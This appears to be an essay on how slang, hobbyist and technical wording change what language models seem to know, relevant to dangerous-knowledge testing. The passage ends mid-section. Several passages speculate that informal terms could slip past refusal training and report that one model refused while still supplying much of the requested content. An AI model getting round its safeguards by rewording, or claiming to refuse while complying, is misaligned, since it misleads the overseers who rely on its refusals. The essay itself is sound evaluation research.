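# Slang, Hobbyist Terms and Technical Vocabulary in Testing What Language Models Know

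## What the question asks and what a test score measures

Large language models learn patterns from very large collections of text and use them to answer questions, write prose and carry out tasks. The text includes textbooks, journal articles, forum threads, recipes, film subtitles and shop pages, whose writers use different names for the same things. Changing the name used in a question may change how well a model answers, or whether it declines to answer. For most subjects this is only an inconvenience, but where knowledge could help someone cause serious harm, it affects how far anyone can trust the tests that developers use to judge a model's risk.

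### One thing, several names

Linguists use the word register for the variety of language that suits a setting or an audience, such as slang, plain speech or technical prose. For example, many beginners in photography buy a lens with a focal length of 50 millimetres that does not zoom. On forums, its owners call it a "nifty fifty". This is slang, the informal words that a group or region uses, often with a meaning that the dictionary form does not show. They also call it a "fifty prime", which is hobbyist vocabulary, the working terms of amateurs in a practical pursuit. These terms are often precise but absent from textbooks. A person without training would use plain language and ask for "a lens that doesn't zoom", while an optics text would call it a "50 mm fixed-focal-length lens". That is technical vocabulary, the standard terms of a science or profession, including systematic names such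 as sodium hydrogencarbonate for baking soda.

The borders between slang, hobbyist terms and technical vocabulary are loose (manufacturers have long used "prime" in their catalogues), and the names are rarely perfect synonyms. "A lens that doesn't zoom" also fits a wide-angle lens. The meaning of slang can also shift with place. In *Toward Informal Language Processing*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2024) give the example of "blazing", which can mean excellent in the United States and angry in Britain. They collected sentences from film subtitles and wrote literal paraphrases of the slang, pairing "that jacket is blazing" with "that jacket is excellent". Any difference in a model's response to the two sentences then comes from that one word.

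A comparison of this kind is a paired test, which asks the same question in two wordings and compares the results item by item. Aguiar, Zweigenbaum and Naderi (2025) ran one on a harmless medical task in *Am I eligible?*. They took 50 patient descriptions in medical language, rewrote them as a patient might talk, and asked four open-source models whether each patient qualified for particular clinical trials. The models' F1 scores, a measure out of 100 that penalizes both false alarms and misses, ranged from 56.5 to 71.8 in patients' language and from 64.7 to 73.1 in medical language. The top scores differ by about one point and the bottom scores by about eight. Part of the drop may come from information lost in the rewriting. "Dyslipidemia" became "cholesterol", and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis became "sclerosis", which a reader could also take to mean multiple sclerosis.

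### Why the wording of a test matters

A dangerous-knowledge test is a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm. Many such tests are multiple-choice, including WMDP, which the research group Epoch AI says tests hazardous knowledge only "in textbook-like fashion". Developers publish the results in the reports that accompany new models and, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) points out, cite them there to support claims about risk. The results also inform decisions about safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI treated its GPT-5.6 Sol model as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry and therefore kept a set of safeguards in place. Anthropic also drew on its testing when it released Claude Opus 4.6 under its AI Safety Level 3 protection standard.

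If a high score leads to safeguards, a low score can justify leaving them off, but low scores are hard to interpret. McCaslin and colleagues list three possible causes: the model lacks the capability, the testers failed to draw it out, or safeguards held it back and nobody tried hard enough to get around them.

Elicitation is the way a test gets at what a model can do, including how its questions are worded. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common techniques, such as prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to outside tools, or generating several answers and keeping the best. According to the institute, the gains can match those from using five to twenty times more computing power in training. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes the European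 Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as requiring signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation that minimizes underestimates of a model's capabilities. Neither the protocol's list of techniques nor the code's mentions register, though the code's includes "prompt engineering", which is broad enough to cover it.

Safeguards include refusal training, in which developers train a model to decline harmful requests, for instance by rewarding refusals. Unlearning is a separate technique that aims to remove knowledge from the model. A model with refusal training may still have knowledge that it does not give out, so SecureBio, an organization that tests models for biological risk, asks developers for versions without safety filters or safety training. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* calls a version with neither content filters nor learned refusals "railfree" or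 "helpful-only".

An apparently minor choice in a test's design can hide a newer model's advance. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe a virology test on which OpenAI's o1 and its successor o3 both scored 59% when they had to pick one right answer per question. When they had to mark every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. This example concerns answer format, not register, but it makes a similar effect from wording plausible. Outsiders would struggle to check for one, because Reed and colleagues examined three developers' reports from spring 2025 and found that none gave full details of elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that without those details, a claim about capability is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". A test written entirely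 in technical prose is one such configuration. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) holds more broadly that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

### Two rival expectations

There are two decent reasons to expect a model to show more knowledge when a question uses informal names. First, amateurs share much practical knowledge in their own words. Advice on which copies of a cheap lens focus badly, and what to do about it, appears in threads about the "nifty fifty" and is unlikely to appear in an optics textbook. A question that uses the nickname might bring up that material when the textbook term would not. Second, if the harmful requests in a developer's training data mostly used technical terms, the model may have learned to associate refusal with those terms and could fail to refuse a request that uses an informal name. SecureBio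 tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found that refusals sometimes weakened when the construction of a prompt changed, though its testers did not study register and were not trying hard to break the safeguards.

The opposite expectation is about equally reasonable. Technical names are less ambiguous. Sodium hydrogencarbonate is one compound, while "soda" may be a drink, a raising agent or a cleaning product. Technical names also appear in more reliable sources, such as reference works and papers that somebody checked.

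*Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on the quality of sources. The researchers sorted a large English web collection by register and trained some models on a single register and others on mixtures. Discussion forums made up about 314 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of the collection, and wikis and other information sites about 695 billion. Averaged over nine benchmarks, the model trained on forums did noticeably worse than those trained on descriptions or how-to texts, and adding forum text to a good mixture lowered the result. Information sites gave the best scores on school and university exam questions. How-to texts did very well on physical common sense but came near the bottom on those exams, so ranking sources on a single scale would be misleading. The models had only 1.7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and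 the ranking of single sources comes from models that each learned from one kind of text, while a commercial model learns from many kinds together. The experiment also did not establish that a slang term in a question steers a model towards what it learned from forums, which both expectations assume.

The closest direct evidence concerns proper names. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for the same fact under different names, using Wikipedia's redirects, the alternative titles that forward a reader to the main article. Changing the name made some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. Pythia-12B gave the correct occupation for the DJ David Guetta but not for "Jack Back", his pseudonym. It got the sport of José García Castro wrong under that name but right under his nickname, "Pepillo II". Variant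 spellings caused little trouble, aliases and abbreviations caused more, and initials were especially hard. Larger models were often, but not always, more consistent.

Nishida and colleagues then counted how often each name appeared in the training text, and how often each person or thing appeared under any name. For alternative names, each count usually correlated with accuracy, even after they controlled for the other. For main titles, the name's count was almost unrelated to accuracy once they controlled for the total. The correlations are small, mostly under 0.2. They suggest that what a model learns under one name is partly available under another, so neither expectation should hold fully. Questions about occupations and sports also give a model no reason to refuse, so these flips come from failures to identify the subject or recall the fact. On topics where a model might refuse, refusal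 would be a further source of difference.

### Splitting a score into its parts

The two expectations concern different stages of answering, and a single score mixes the stages together. It helps to separate recognition (whether the model identifies what a term refers to), willingness (whether it tries to answer instead of refusing or deflecting) and competence (how often it is right when it recognizes the subject and answers). For an open question, where a lucky guess is unlikely,

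P(correct) = P(recognizes) × P(answers, given recognition) × P(correct, given both).

In an invented example, a model is asked the same questions once in technical terms and once in slang. In technical terms, it recognizes the subject of 95% of the questions, answers 60% of those, and gets 80% of its answers right, for a score of 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.456. In slang, it recognizes the subject of 80% of the questions, answers 90% of those, and gets 75% of its answers right, for a score of 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.54.

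Slang scores higher although the model recognizes it less often and answers it less accurately. The whole advantage comes from the model's willingness to answer, which is 50% higher with slang and outweighs the two losses. The advantage is also fragile, since the technical wording would score 0.547 and come out ahead if the model answered 72% of the technical questions it recognized instead of 60%. Someone who saw only the scores, 0.456 for technical wording and 0.54 for slang, might wrongly conclude that this model knows more in slang.

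If a multiple-choice question has four options and the model guesses blindly whenever it doesn't recognize the subject, guessing raises the score by a quarter of the unrecognized share, which is 0.05 × 0.25 for the technical wording and 0.20 × 0.25 for slang. Guessing therefore adds more to the score for whichever wording the model understands less. A quarter is probably too low in practice because, as McCaslin and colleagues note, the options can contain clues to the right answer.

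Testers also differ in how they score refusals. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, counts every refusal as a wrong answer, so that a model cannot improve its accuracy by skipping hard items. That rule is sensible for a licensing exam, but in a test of dangerous knowledge it makes a reluctant model look ignorant. SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and *Cortex* (2026) reproduces these grades. The last grade covers refusals, vague answers and admissions of ignorance, so it does not separate unwillingness to answer from lack of knowledge. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) ranks models by an F1 score, which here balances the share of all questions answered correctly against the share of attempted questions answered correctly. SecureBio reports some results twice, once with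 refusals scored as zero and once with the refused items left out.

These rules can reverse the result. The table applies them to the invented model, assuming that it always attempts a question whose subject it does not recognize and that it would do as well on the questions it refuses as on those it answers.

| Type of question and scoring rule | Technical wording | Slang |
|---|---|---|
| Open question, refusals count as wrong | 0.456 | 0.540 |
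| Open question, F1 score | 0.563 | 0.563 |
| Open question, refused items left out | 0.735 | 0.587 |
| Four options, refusals count as wrong | 0.469 | 0.590 |
| Four options, model has to choose | 0.773 | 0.650 |

The model is the same in every row. Slang scores clearly higher, the same or lower depending on the rule, so a published gap between two wordings means little unless one knows how the testers handled refusals.

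Real models don't always fit the formula. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes opened with a refusal and then supplied much of what the task had asked for. On one task, every run contained a refusal statement, yet the model still earned points. A tester who counts every response with a refusal statement as a refusal will underestimate willingness. Leaving out refused items makes scores harder to compare. On SecureBio's molecular biology test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than half the questions and scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the ones it answered. It may have known more, or the questions it answered may have been easier. The same problem affects any comparison of registers in which one wording draws more refusals. A paired test can reduce it by comparing accuracy only on items that the model answered in both wordings.

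Another way to remove the effect of refusals is to test a helpful-only version of the model. Its willingness is close to 1 under either wording, so any remaining gap comes from recognition and competence. In the invented case, the scores would be 0.76 for technical terms and 0.60 for slang. However, McCaslin and colleagues mention models that scored higher with their safeguards than without them, perhaps because the extra training that removes refusals also reduces ability somewhat.

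## Tests of whether models recognize slang and everyday names

Recognition is the easiest part of a score to study on its own, because a question about the meaning of harmless slang or the name of a bird gives a model no reason to refuse and requires little knowledge beyond the term itself. Still, the published results look contradictory. Models fail almost completely on one test of slang and do fairly well on another. They do better with everyday names for animals than with scientific names in some studies, and much worse in others. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the model had to do with the term and how often the term appears in training text.

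### Predicting a slang word and choosing one

Dilsiz, Srirag and Joshi (2026), in *Far Out*, tested seven models on Australian and Indian English. They started from Wiktionary's lists of slang and took definitions and example sentences from Urban Dictionary, a website where anyone can submit slang. One native speaker of each variety then removed irrelevant or wrong entries, about nine in ten overall. This left 377 phrases, 313 Australian and 64 Indian, each with one example from the web. Australian "smoko", for instance, means a work break, and Indian "prepone" means to move an event earlier. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote four short scenes for nearly every phrase, 1,492 in all.

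The researchers blanked out the slang in each text. In the prediction task, a model filled the blank in its own words. In the selection task, it chose from four slang phrases from the same variety of English, three of them random. Average accuracy in prediction was 0.02, or 0.04 when the prompt mentioned that the answer was Australian or Indian slang, compared with 0.49 in selection. Only the four newer models took the selection task on the generated scenes, but the gap is just as wide within a single model. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, predicted the missing Australian phrase in 3 of 1,232 cases and selected it in 725.

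Scoring explains much of this. The prediction task counts only exact matches, but many blanks have several sensible answers. For example, "lift", "elevator" and "escalator" would all fit a sentence about riding on something instead of taking the stairs. A model called OLMo 2 wrote "pie" where the missing phrase was "maggot bag", Australian slang for a meat pie, and "behemoth" where it was "absolute unit", a very large person. Both answers scored zero, although they suggest that the model had followed the scene.

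Selection is generous in the opposite direction. The model sees the right phrase and only has to find it more fitting than three random ones, which sometimes takes no more than grammar. For a sentence in which somebody has just been bitten by a something, the options were "mossie" (a mosquito), "gonski", "ripping" and "munted". A model that had never met any of them could still drop "ripping" and "munted", because the blank needs a noun. Blind guessing alone gives 0.25. If a model knows a share *k* of the phrases and guesses blindly at the rest, then

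*k* + (1 − *k*)/4 = 0.49, so *k* = 0.32.

Any answers reached by elimination would push that estimate lower still.

A more basic difference is that in prediction the model never sees the slang term, so the task measures whether it would come up with "smoko" unprompted. Many people understand "smoko" but never say it, so a prediction score of 0.03 is weak evidence about whether a model recognizes slang.

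Other work also suggests that models can understand slang without producing it the way people do. Wu and Sun (2025), in *How do Language Models Generate Slang*, asked GPT-4o and Llama 3 to invent slang and compared the results with 9,115 entries from the Online Slang Dictionary. The human entries were fairly balanced between newly coined words and old words with new meanings, whereas both models mostly coined new words. The models' slang also tended towards pleasant, vague subjects such as energy and laughter, while the human slang was often about sex or simply profane. Wu and Sun suspect that this is partly because models are trained to avoid offence. They also note that large models have done well in earlier studies of interpreting slang.

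Dilsiz and colleagues had native speakers examine 120 of OLMo 2's worst predictions. In 35, the model named the literal thing or used a general word with a similar meaning. Another 47 were close to the topic but changed the meaning or got the scene wrong, and 38 were incoherent or unrelated, half of them from the Australian web examples. The researchers conclude that most errors show partial understanding, which is probably right. The sample may even understate the share that do, since the researchers picked the predictions least similar to the correct answers.

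The models scored higher on Indian slang than on Australian slang in the selection task (0.54 against 0.44), though 64 phrases is a small sample. They also scored higher on web examples than on generated scenes when predicting with the hint (0.07 against 0.02), perhaps because Urban Dictionary was in their training data. Three of the seven models date from 2018 and 2019, and none is large, so current commercial models would very likely score higher on both tasks.

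### Defining a slang word with and without help

Asking for a definition is a more direct test. Denitto and Savoldi (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, did this with queer slang, using 77 terms and 1,024 sentences from Urban Dictionary. They asked four models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, to define each term in one to three sentences. They gave the model the term either alone or with an example sentence, and assigned it the role of either a general language expert or an expert in queer internet slang.

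All four models did worst when given only the term and the general prompt. The automatic scores, which compare a model's definition with reference definitions, barely changed between conditions, so the 200 definitions that the researchers graded by hand provide clearer evidence.

| Model and condition | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, bare term | 70% | 4% | 26% |
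| Claude Sonnet 4.6, slang prompt and example | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout, bare term | 64% | 8% | 28% |
| Llama 4 Scout, slang prompt and example | 90% | 10% | 0% |

Each row covers only 50 definitions, so the differences between the two models mean little, but the added help had a large effect. The hand-graded comparison changed the prompt and the example together, so it cannot separate their effects. In the automatic scores, the improvement was small, and either change alone usually produced most of it.

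Many of the failures came from words with more than one meaning. Without context, the models tended to define "bear" as the animal, which is a reasonable answer to the question they got. The prompt had told them to list several meanings only when both were frequent in similar contexts. Such ambiguity is also common in real text. When Denitto and Savoldi searched Urban Dictionary for their terms, 58% of the 3,184 sentences they found used the term in an unrelated sense. Part of the error rate on terms shown without context therefore reflects an unclear question, and the models may know the slang meaning well.

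The models failed on rare coinages for a different reason. Neither hand-graded model could define "lesbotorium" without context, but both worked out its meaning from the example sentence. The sentence supplied the meaning of a word they apparently did not know, rather than helping them choose among meanings they already knew.

The results with context are the relevant ones for judging whether slang draws out more knowledge, because people seldom type a bare term. A question about why a "nifty fifty" focuses badly at close range already makes it fairly clear that the term refers to a lens. But a model that infers the meaning from the question has not necessarily been trained on any forum threads that use the nickname. It may then answer from the same textbook material that the technical term would have brought up, in which case the slang would not draw out any more knowledge.

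### Familiar slang and rare slang

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so earlier studies measured knowledge of slang by comparing the probability of a slang word with that of its literal paraphrase in the same place. Sun and colleagues did this with their film subtitles, dividing the probability of "blazing" by that of "excellent", for example. A ratio above 1 means the model gives the slang word a higher probability. Work from 2021 and 2022 had found much lower probabilities for slang than for literal equivalents, which suggested that models such as BERT, released in 2018, had learned little slang. By 2024, Sun and colleagues had found that GPT-3 gave slang much higher probabilities than BERT or its successor RoBERTa did.

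All three models were more confident about American slang than British slang, and they often gave American slang a higher probability than its literal paraphrase. The gap was smallest for GPT-3. The comparison used 59 American and 161 British pairs. However, the models were usually better at detecting British slang in a sentence. In one American sentence, GPT-3 gave "pissed" about 1.6 times the probability of "angry" but failed to flag it as slang.

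Sun and colleagues explain both results by frequency. American slang probably appears more often in the training text, so the models assign it a higher probability and treat it as ordinary vocabulary, while rarer British slang is easier to distinguish. GPT-3's internal representations also did not place a word's slang meaning closer to its ordinary one than older models did, which would be expected if GPT-3 had learned how slang generally extends a word's meaning, as when "burning brightly" becomes "excellent". The researchers think that GPT-3 instead stores frequent slang uses as additional ordinary meanings.

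If that is correct, "slang" is not a useful category for predicting what a model will recognize, because a very common slang word could be easier than an uncommon technical one. But Sun and colleagues inferred the frequencies from the models' behaviour. They did not count words in the training text, which researchers who study images have done.

### Common and scientific names of species

Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting Scientific Names for Zero-Shot Species Recognition*, used OpenCLIP, an open version of a model that learns from pictures and their captions. OpenCLIP turns a picture into one list of numbers and a piece of text into another, and training brings the two lists closer together when the picture and text match. To identify an animal, the model compares its photograph with texts such as "a photo of Lepus timidus" (a hare) and "a photo of Ciconia nigra" (a stork),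 and picks the closest match. It doesn't first need to be trained on labelled photographs of these species.

The researchers replaced the scientific names with English common names, so that *Lepus timidus* became "mountain hare". They also counted how often each name appeared in the captions of LAION-400M, the roughly 400 million image-caption pairs that OpenCLIP was trained on. They then built a third set of prompts using whichever of a species' two names was more frequent. The table gives the results for the larger of two OpenCLIP models.

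| Test set | Scientific names found in captions | Accuracy, scientific | Accuracy, common | Accuracy, more frequent name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed organisms, 810 species | 468 | 9.21% | 20.17% | 20.32% |
| Birds (semi-Aves), 200 species | 173 | 11.10% | 59.00% | 58.45% |
| Birds (CUB), 200 species | 190 | 6.92% | 76.27% | 76.70% |
| Flowers, 102 types | 98 | 77.28% | 73.49% | 78.95% |

Using common names instead of scientific ones doubled accuracy on the mixed set and raised it about fivefold on the first set of birds. The paper's headline figure of two to five times comes from these two results. On the CUB birds, accuracy rose elevenfold. Adding GPT-4's descriptions of shape and colour to the scientific names helped much less, so the problem was mainly the names.

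Plants were the exception. In the mixed set, the smaller model identified 9.4% of plants by common name and 10.8% by scientific name, compared with 37.6% and 6.1% of birds. Scientific names also worked slightly better for flowers. Parashar and colleagues suggest that the captions cover plants' scientific names better, and report that 65% of the scientific names for plants in the mixed set appeared there. Their totals imply a modestly lower figure, about 53%, for all the other organisms.

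The captions contained 95% of the scientific names of the CUB birds and 96% of those of the flowers, yet accuracy was 7% for the birds and 77% for the flowers, so whether a name occurs in the captions can't explain the results by itself. The number of times each name occurs could account for the difference. It may also help that many plants' scientific names contain an ordinary English word, as *Magnolia grandiflora* does.

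Prompting with whichever name is more frequent in the captions is a better test of whether informality or frequency helps. If informality helped, always using the common name should work best. Frequency would instead favor the scientific name for some species, such as the magpie, because *Pica pica* occurs in the captions more often than "common magpie". Across four test sets and two model sizes, the more frequent name beat the scientific name in all eight comparisons and the common name in seven. The margins over common names were about five to six points for flowers and mostly under one point elsewhere, since the common name is usually the more frequent one for birds.

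### From two names to many

Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, extended the method to everyday objects, cars, food, pets and textures. Most things have more than two names, so the researchers asked ChatGPT for common ways of referring to each one and searched the captions for every synonym. A search for "tiger" also finds tiger sharks and the golfer Tiger Woods, so to estimate how often captions mention the animal, they gave each caption and a definition to another language model, Llama 2, which removed the irrelevant captions. They adjusted the definitions until at least 85% of the captions kept for each thing were relevant in a small sample checked by hand.

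The models were poor at recognizing things that captions rarely mention. But a common thing can be listed under a rare name, and then using a more common name helps. "ATM", for example, occurs about ten times as often as "cash machine". Replacing each original name with its most frequent synonym raised average accuracy over eight test sets from 62.6% to 66.0%. Accuracy rose most on flowers, from 68.0% to 76.6%, and by only 0.2 points on the CUB birds, which already had common names.

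The most frequent synonym is sometimes a scientific name. For the flower labeled "thorn apple" in the test set, it was "datura", the Latin name of the genus. The image generator DALL-E 3 drew a flower with unwanted thorns when asked for a thorn apple, and another generator, SD-XL, drew an apple with thorns. Both drew the flower correctly when asked for a datura.

Frequency alone could also mislead, because OpenCLIP might confuse "big cat", which ChatGPT offered as a synonym for "tiger", with the test set's "tabby cat". The researchers therefore kept a synonym only if OpenCLIP placed it closer to the original name than to any other name in the test set, a step they describe as crucial. Nobody has labelled all of LAION, so they could not measure how many relevant captions their counts missed. A caption may also leave out things that are plainly visible in the picture.

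### German names

A German benchmark distinguishes everyday names from frequent ones more clearly. In *Benchmarking Vision Language Models on German Factual Data*, Peinl and Tischler (2025) showed photographs to models that combine an image encoder with a full language model, and asked in German and in English what the photographs showed. For animals that live in Germany, the table shows how often each model got the scientific name and the German name when asked in German, and the English name when asked in English.

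| Model | Scientific name | German name | English name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | 71.3% | 25.8% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 60.7% | 28.1% | 59.3% |
| Pixtral 12B | 52.5% | 20.6% | 40.7% |
| InternVL 2.5 38B | 49.2% | 18.0% | 39.7% |
| Ovis1.6 Gemma2 9B | 37.0% | 37.7% | 47.3% |
| Ovis1.6 Gemma2 27B | 31.2% | 27.9% | 36.6% |
| PaliGemma 2 | 1.0% | 15.9% | 25.6% |

The top four models could give the scientific name for roughly 50% to 70% of the animals but the German name for only 18% to 28%. When both questions were in English, accuracy on English and scientific names differed by only 0 to 14 points. The pattern depends on the model: the two Ovis models did about equally well with scientific and German names, and PaliGemma 2 could hardly produce any scientific names. Strict marking does not explain the low German scores, because the graders accepted "badger" for the European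 badger and even the name of the family for many insects.

The German names are everyday words for German speakers, just as "mallard" is for English speakers. If being an everyday name were an advantage in itself, the advantage should have appeared in both languages. Frequency is the natural explanation, since most models learn from far more English text than German. However, Peinl and Tischler did not count how often the names occur, and the language of the question changed along with the name.

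To check where the failure arose, they took a few animals and plants that a model had identified by scientific name but not in German, and asked for translations in text alone. None of the three models could turn the scientific name into the German one, and only one of five attempts from English worked. When translating from German, the models got three of five right. Llama, for example, gave *Fringilla coelebs* for "Buchfink" (a chaffinch) but could not give "Buchfink" for *Fringilla coelebs*. The language model inside Llama gave the same answers without the image training. Five examples are very few, but they suggest that a model can understand a German name that it fails to produce, much as with the Australian slang.

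A newer benchmark shows how much the question format can affect such comparisons. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open models on 100,000 photographs of organisms. The models gave the right common name 3.9% of the time when they had no options to choose from, and 64.5% of the time when they had four options for the same photographs. The researchers' conclusion that this proves the knowledge is present seems too strong, because the wrong options could be any member of the same taxonomic class. A model that could tell a duck from a sparrow would often choose correctly without knowing which kind of duck was in the photograph.

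The models also gave the scientific name more often than the common one (12.3% against 3.9%), which looks like the reverse of the OpenCLIP result. Exact matching probably explains some of the difference, because an animal may have several good English names and only the one on file counts as correct. BioCLIP-2, a specialist model, picks a species instead of writing a name, and the researchers read the other names from a database. It scored 54.4% for scientific names and 50.0% for common ones, a smaller gap.

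### Does frequency decide?

How frequently a name is used explains all of these cases at least roughly. The idea that informality itself helps fails for plants, datura and German animals, and it does not explain why American and British slang should differ. The frequency explanation would also apply to medicines, which often have both a brand name and a generic one.

However, the name has to be common in the intended sense. "Bear" is an extremely common word, but models still missed its slang meaning when nothing in the prompt pointed to it. "Big cat" was a risky name for a tiger for a similar reason. A rare technical term with one meaning can therefore work better than a common nickname with five, unless the rest of the question makes the meaning clear.

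Nishida and colleagues found that the frequency of the thing named also matters in language models, though their correlations between frequency and accuracy were small. Other properties of a name, such as its spelling or its resemblance to familiar words, may also affect accuracy. None of these studies trained two otherwise identical models on text that differed only in how often a name appeared, which would be the direct way to establish cause. Frequency is the best single predictor so far, but it leaves much unexplained.

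The species studies also provide less evidence about slang than the term "common name" might suggest. "Mountain hare" and "black stork" are plain language, but they are also the standard English names in field guides, and a birdwatcher would consider them correct. None of these experiments tested the nicknames that birdwatchers use among themselves.

### From pictures to text

Models also seem to handle rare names poorly in text alone. In 2023, Parashar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to describe *Ponana citrina*, a small insect, and it could not. The German translations also failed without any picture.

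The effect is probably smaller in language models. OpenCLIP learns names from captions, most of which give an animal only one name. A language model is also trained on encyclopedias and field guides that give both "mountain hare" and *Lepus timidus*, so it can connect what it has learned under each name. A twofold or elevenfold gain from changing the name would be surprising in a large language model, except perhaps for very obscure names.

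Whether the name is in the question or the answer also matters. OpenCLIP receives the name in its prompt, and so does a language model in a paired test of slang against technical terms. In the German benchmark, the model had to produce the name itself. The model's low scores for German names are therefore weak evidence of how well it would answer a question containing "Buchfink", and the translation checks suggest that it would do better.

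All the image tests measure recognition but not competence, because they cover only the organism's name and no further facts about it. OpenCLIP matches a photograph to "black stork" more reliably than to *Ciconia nigra*, but that does not show whether a language model knows more about where black storks nest when the question uses the English name.

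## Experiments that swap technical terms for plain ones

Recognizing a name is only the first step in answering a question about what it refers to. To test the later steps, several teams reworded harmless questions, mostly medical ones, and checked whether models' answers changed. The differences were usually small. But many of the rewordings changed more than the register, and some of the tests could not have detected a gap in what a model knows.

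### More specific words

Schreiter (2024), in *Prompt Engineering*, tested whether more specific vocabulary helps models answer questions in science, medicine and law. A program replaced the nouns, verbs or adjectives in each question with related words from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns and verbs from general to specific. It chose a general, an intermediate and a specific replacement for each word, and swapped a third, two thirds or all of the replaceable words, producing nine altered versions of each question. Four models answered them, from the small Flan-T5-XL to Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters. The questions came from two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and GPQA, and from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

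For each model, test and part of speech, Schreiter calculated the correlation between accuracy and the average specificity of the wording. There were too few adjectives to analyse, which left 24 correlations. Only five were statistically significant, and Schreiter concludes that greater specificity has no substantial general effect. But all five were negative, and four involved verbs. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 24, so more specific verbs may well have lowered accuracy somewhat, especially in the arithmetic problems.

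The swapping itself probably caused much of the harm. Mistral Large 2 had its largest loss, 0.154, when the most general words replaced all the replaceable nouns, so overly specific words are unlikely to explain that loss. The replacements were also often not synonyms. One of Schreiter's examples changes "dog" to "poodle", which doesn't affect the answer to an arithmetic problem, but a similar change in a medical question could change the right answer. The program also used a language model to identify the intended sense of each word, and that model was right only 79% of the time in a small check.

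Schreiter also reports that the models did best in a middle range of specificity. This finding is weak because it is based on the number of correct answers at each level, not the proportion. If most questions fall in the middle range, most correct answers will too, even if specificity has no effect.

Specificity also differs from register. "Poodle" is more specific than "dog" but no more technical, and *Canis familiaris* is a technical name for the same animals as "dog". The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a question uses a plain name for exactly the same thing.

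### Two wordings, one set of evidence

Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, changed the register more directly. They mainly studied framing, meaning whether a model reaches a different conclusion when asked if a treatment works than when asked if it doesn't. They built 6,614 pairs of questions from Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of medical trials. Of these pairs, 726 were in plain language and the rest were technical. In one case, "Does adjuvant radiotherapy and/or chemotherapy work for uterine carcinosarcoma?" became "Does treatment after surgery work for womb cancer?"

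Eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered the questions using abstracts of the relevant trials included in the prompt. Another model then classified each answer by whether it described the outcome with the treatment as higher, lower, the same or uncertain. Two answers agreed if they fell into the same category.

| Pair of questions | Agreement, technical wording | Agreement, plain wording |
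|---|---|---|
| Same positive question asked twice | 76.1% | 75.5% |
| One positive, one negative | 71.5% | 71.9% |

Negative framing lowered agreement by 4.6 points with technical wording and by 3.6 points with plain wording. The difference between these drops, which is the interaction between framing and register, was not significant (p = 0.49). The overall difference in agreement between the registers was not significant either (p = 0.86). Its standard error is consistent with a gap of at most about one percentage point in either direction, so any effect of register on agreement was probably very small.

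The agreement scores do not measure accuracy, and each pair used a single register. The researchers did not compare a model's answer about "womb cancer" with its answer about "uterine carcinosarcoma". A model could consistently reach one conclusion in plain language and the opposite one in technical language without lowering its agreement scores.

Supplying the abstracts also meant that the model did not have to recall anything about the disease. The abstracts contained the evidence, along with the technical terms that the plain question lacked. If a model had learned far more about the disease under its technical name, this design would probably hide the difference, so the study cannot show whether register affects access to stored knowledge. Yun and colleagues suggest that the shared abstracts may have reduced the effect of wording. They also point out that a system that finds its own documents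 might retrieve different ones for a plain question.

### Patients' wording

The clinical-trial matching task of Aguiar and colleagues was also open-book, since the models could read each trial's eligibility criteria. In that study, however, plain wording lowered the scores of all four models, by widely varying amounts. These are the F1 scores with the simpler of the two prompts.

| Model | Patient's language | Medical language | Difference |
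|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 71.8 | 73.1 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.1 | 65.5 | 1.4 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 66.0 | 72.1 | 6.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 60.7 | 70.8 | 10.1 |

The gap ranged from 1.8 points for the smaller Qwen model to 14.7 for Mixtral with a second prompt that told the model to act as a medical practitioner.

One likely reason plain language mattered here, but not in the study of trial abstracts, is that the patient's description was the only source of facts about the patient. The abstracts can supply the exact disease when a question is about "womb cancer", but the eligibility criteria can't show which kind of sclerosis a patient has if the patient writes only "sclerosis".

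The rewriting also changed more than the vocabulary. The patients' versions added emotion ("so I'm kind of scared") and averaged 116 words, against 98 for the medical versions. They still contained an average of 21 terms from a standard medical vocabulary, against 25 in the originals, so the terminology differed fairly mildly. Losing detail occasionally helped. Qwen2.5 14B wrongly ruled out a woman with osteoarthritis when given the medical description, because it inferred another possible disease from one of her symptoms. The plain version simplified the findings of her physical examination, and the model got it right.

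*CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025), a medical benchmark in 15 languages, includes a test that comes closer to measuring stored knowledge. One of its 18 tasks uses factual multiple-choice questions rephrased as a layperson might ask them. The researchers compared the accuracy of 13 models on the original and rephrased questions, averaging the results over three groups of languages according to how much text is available in them.

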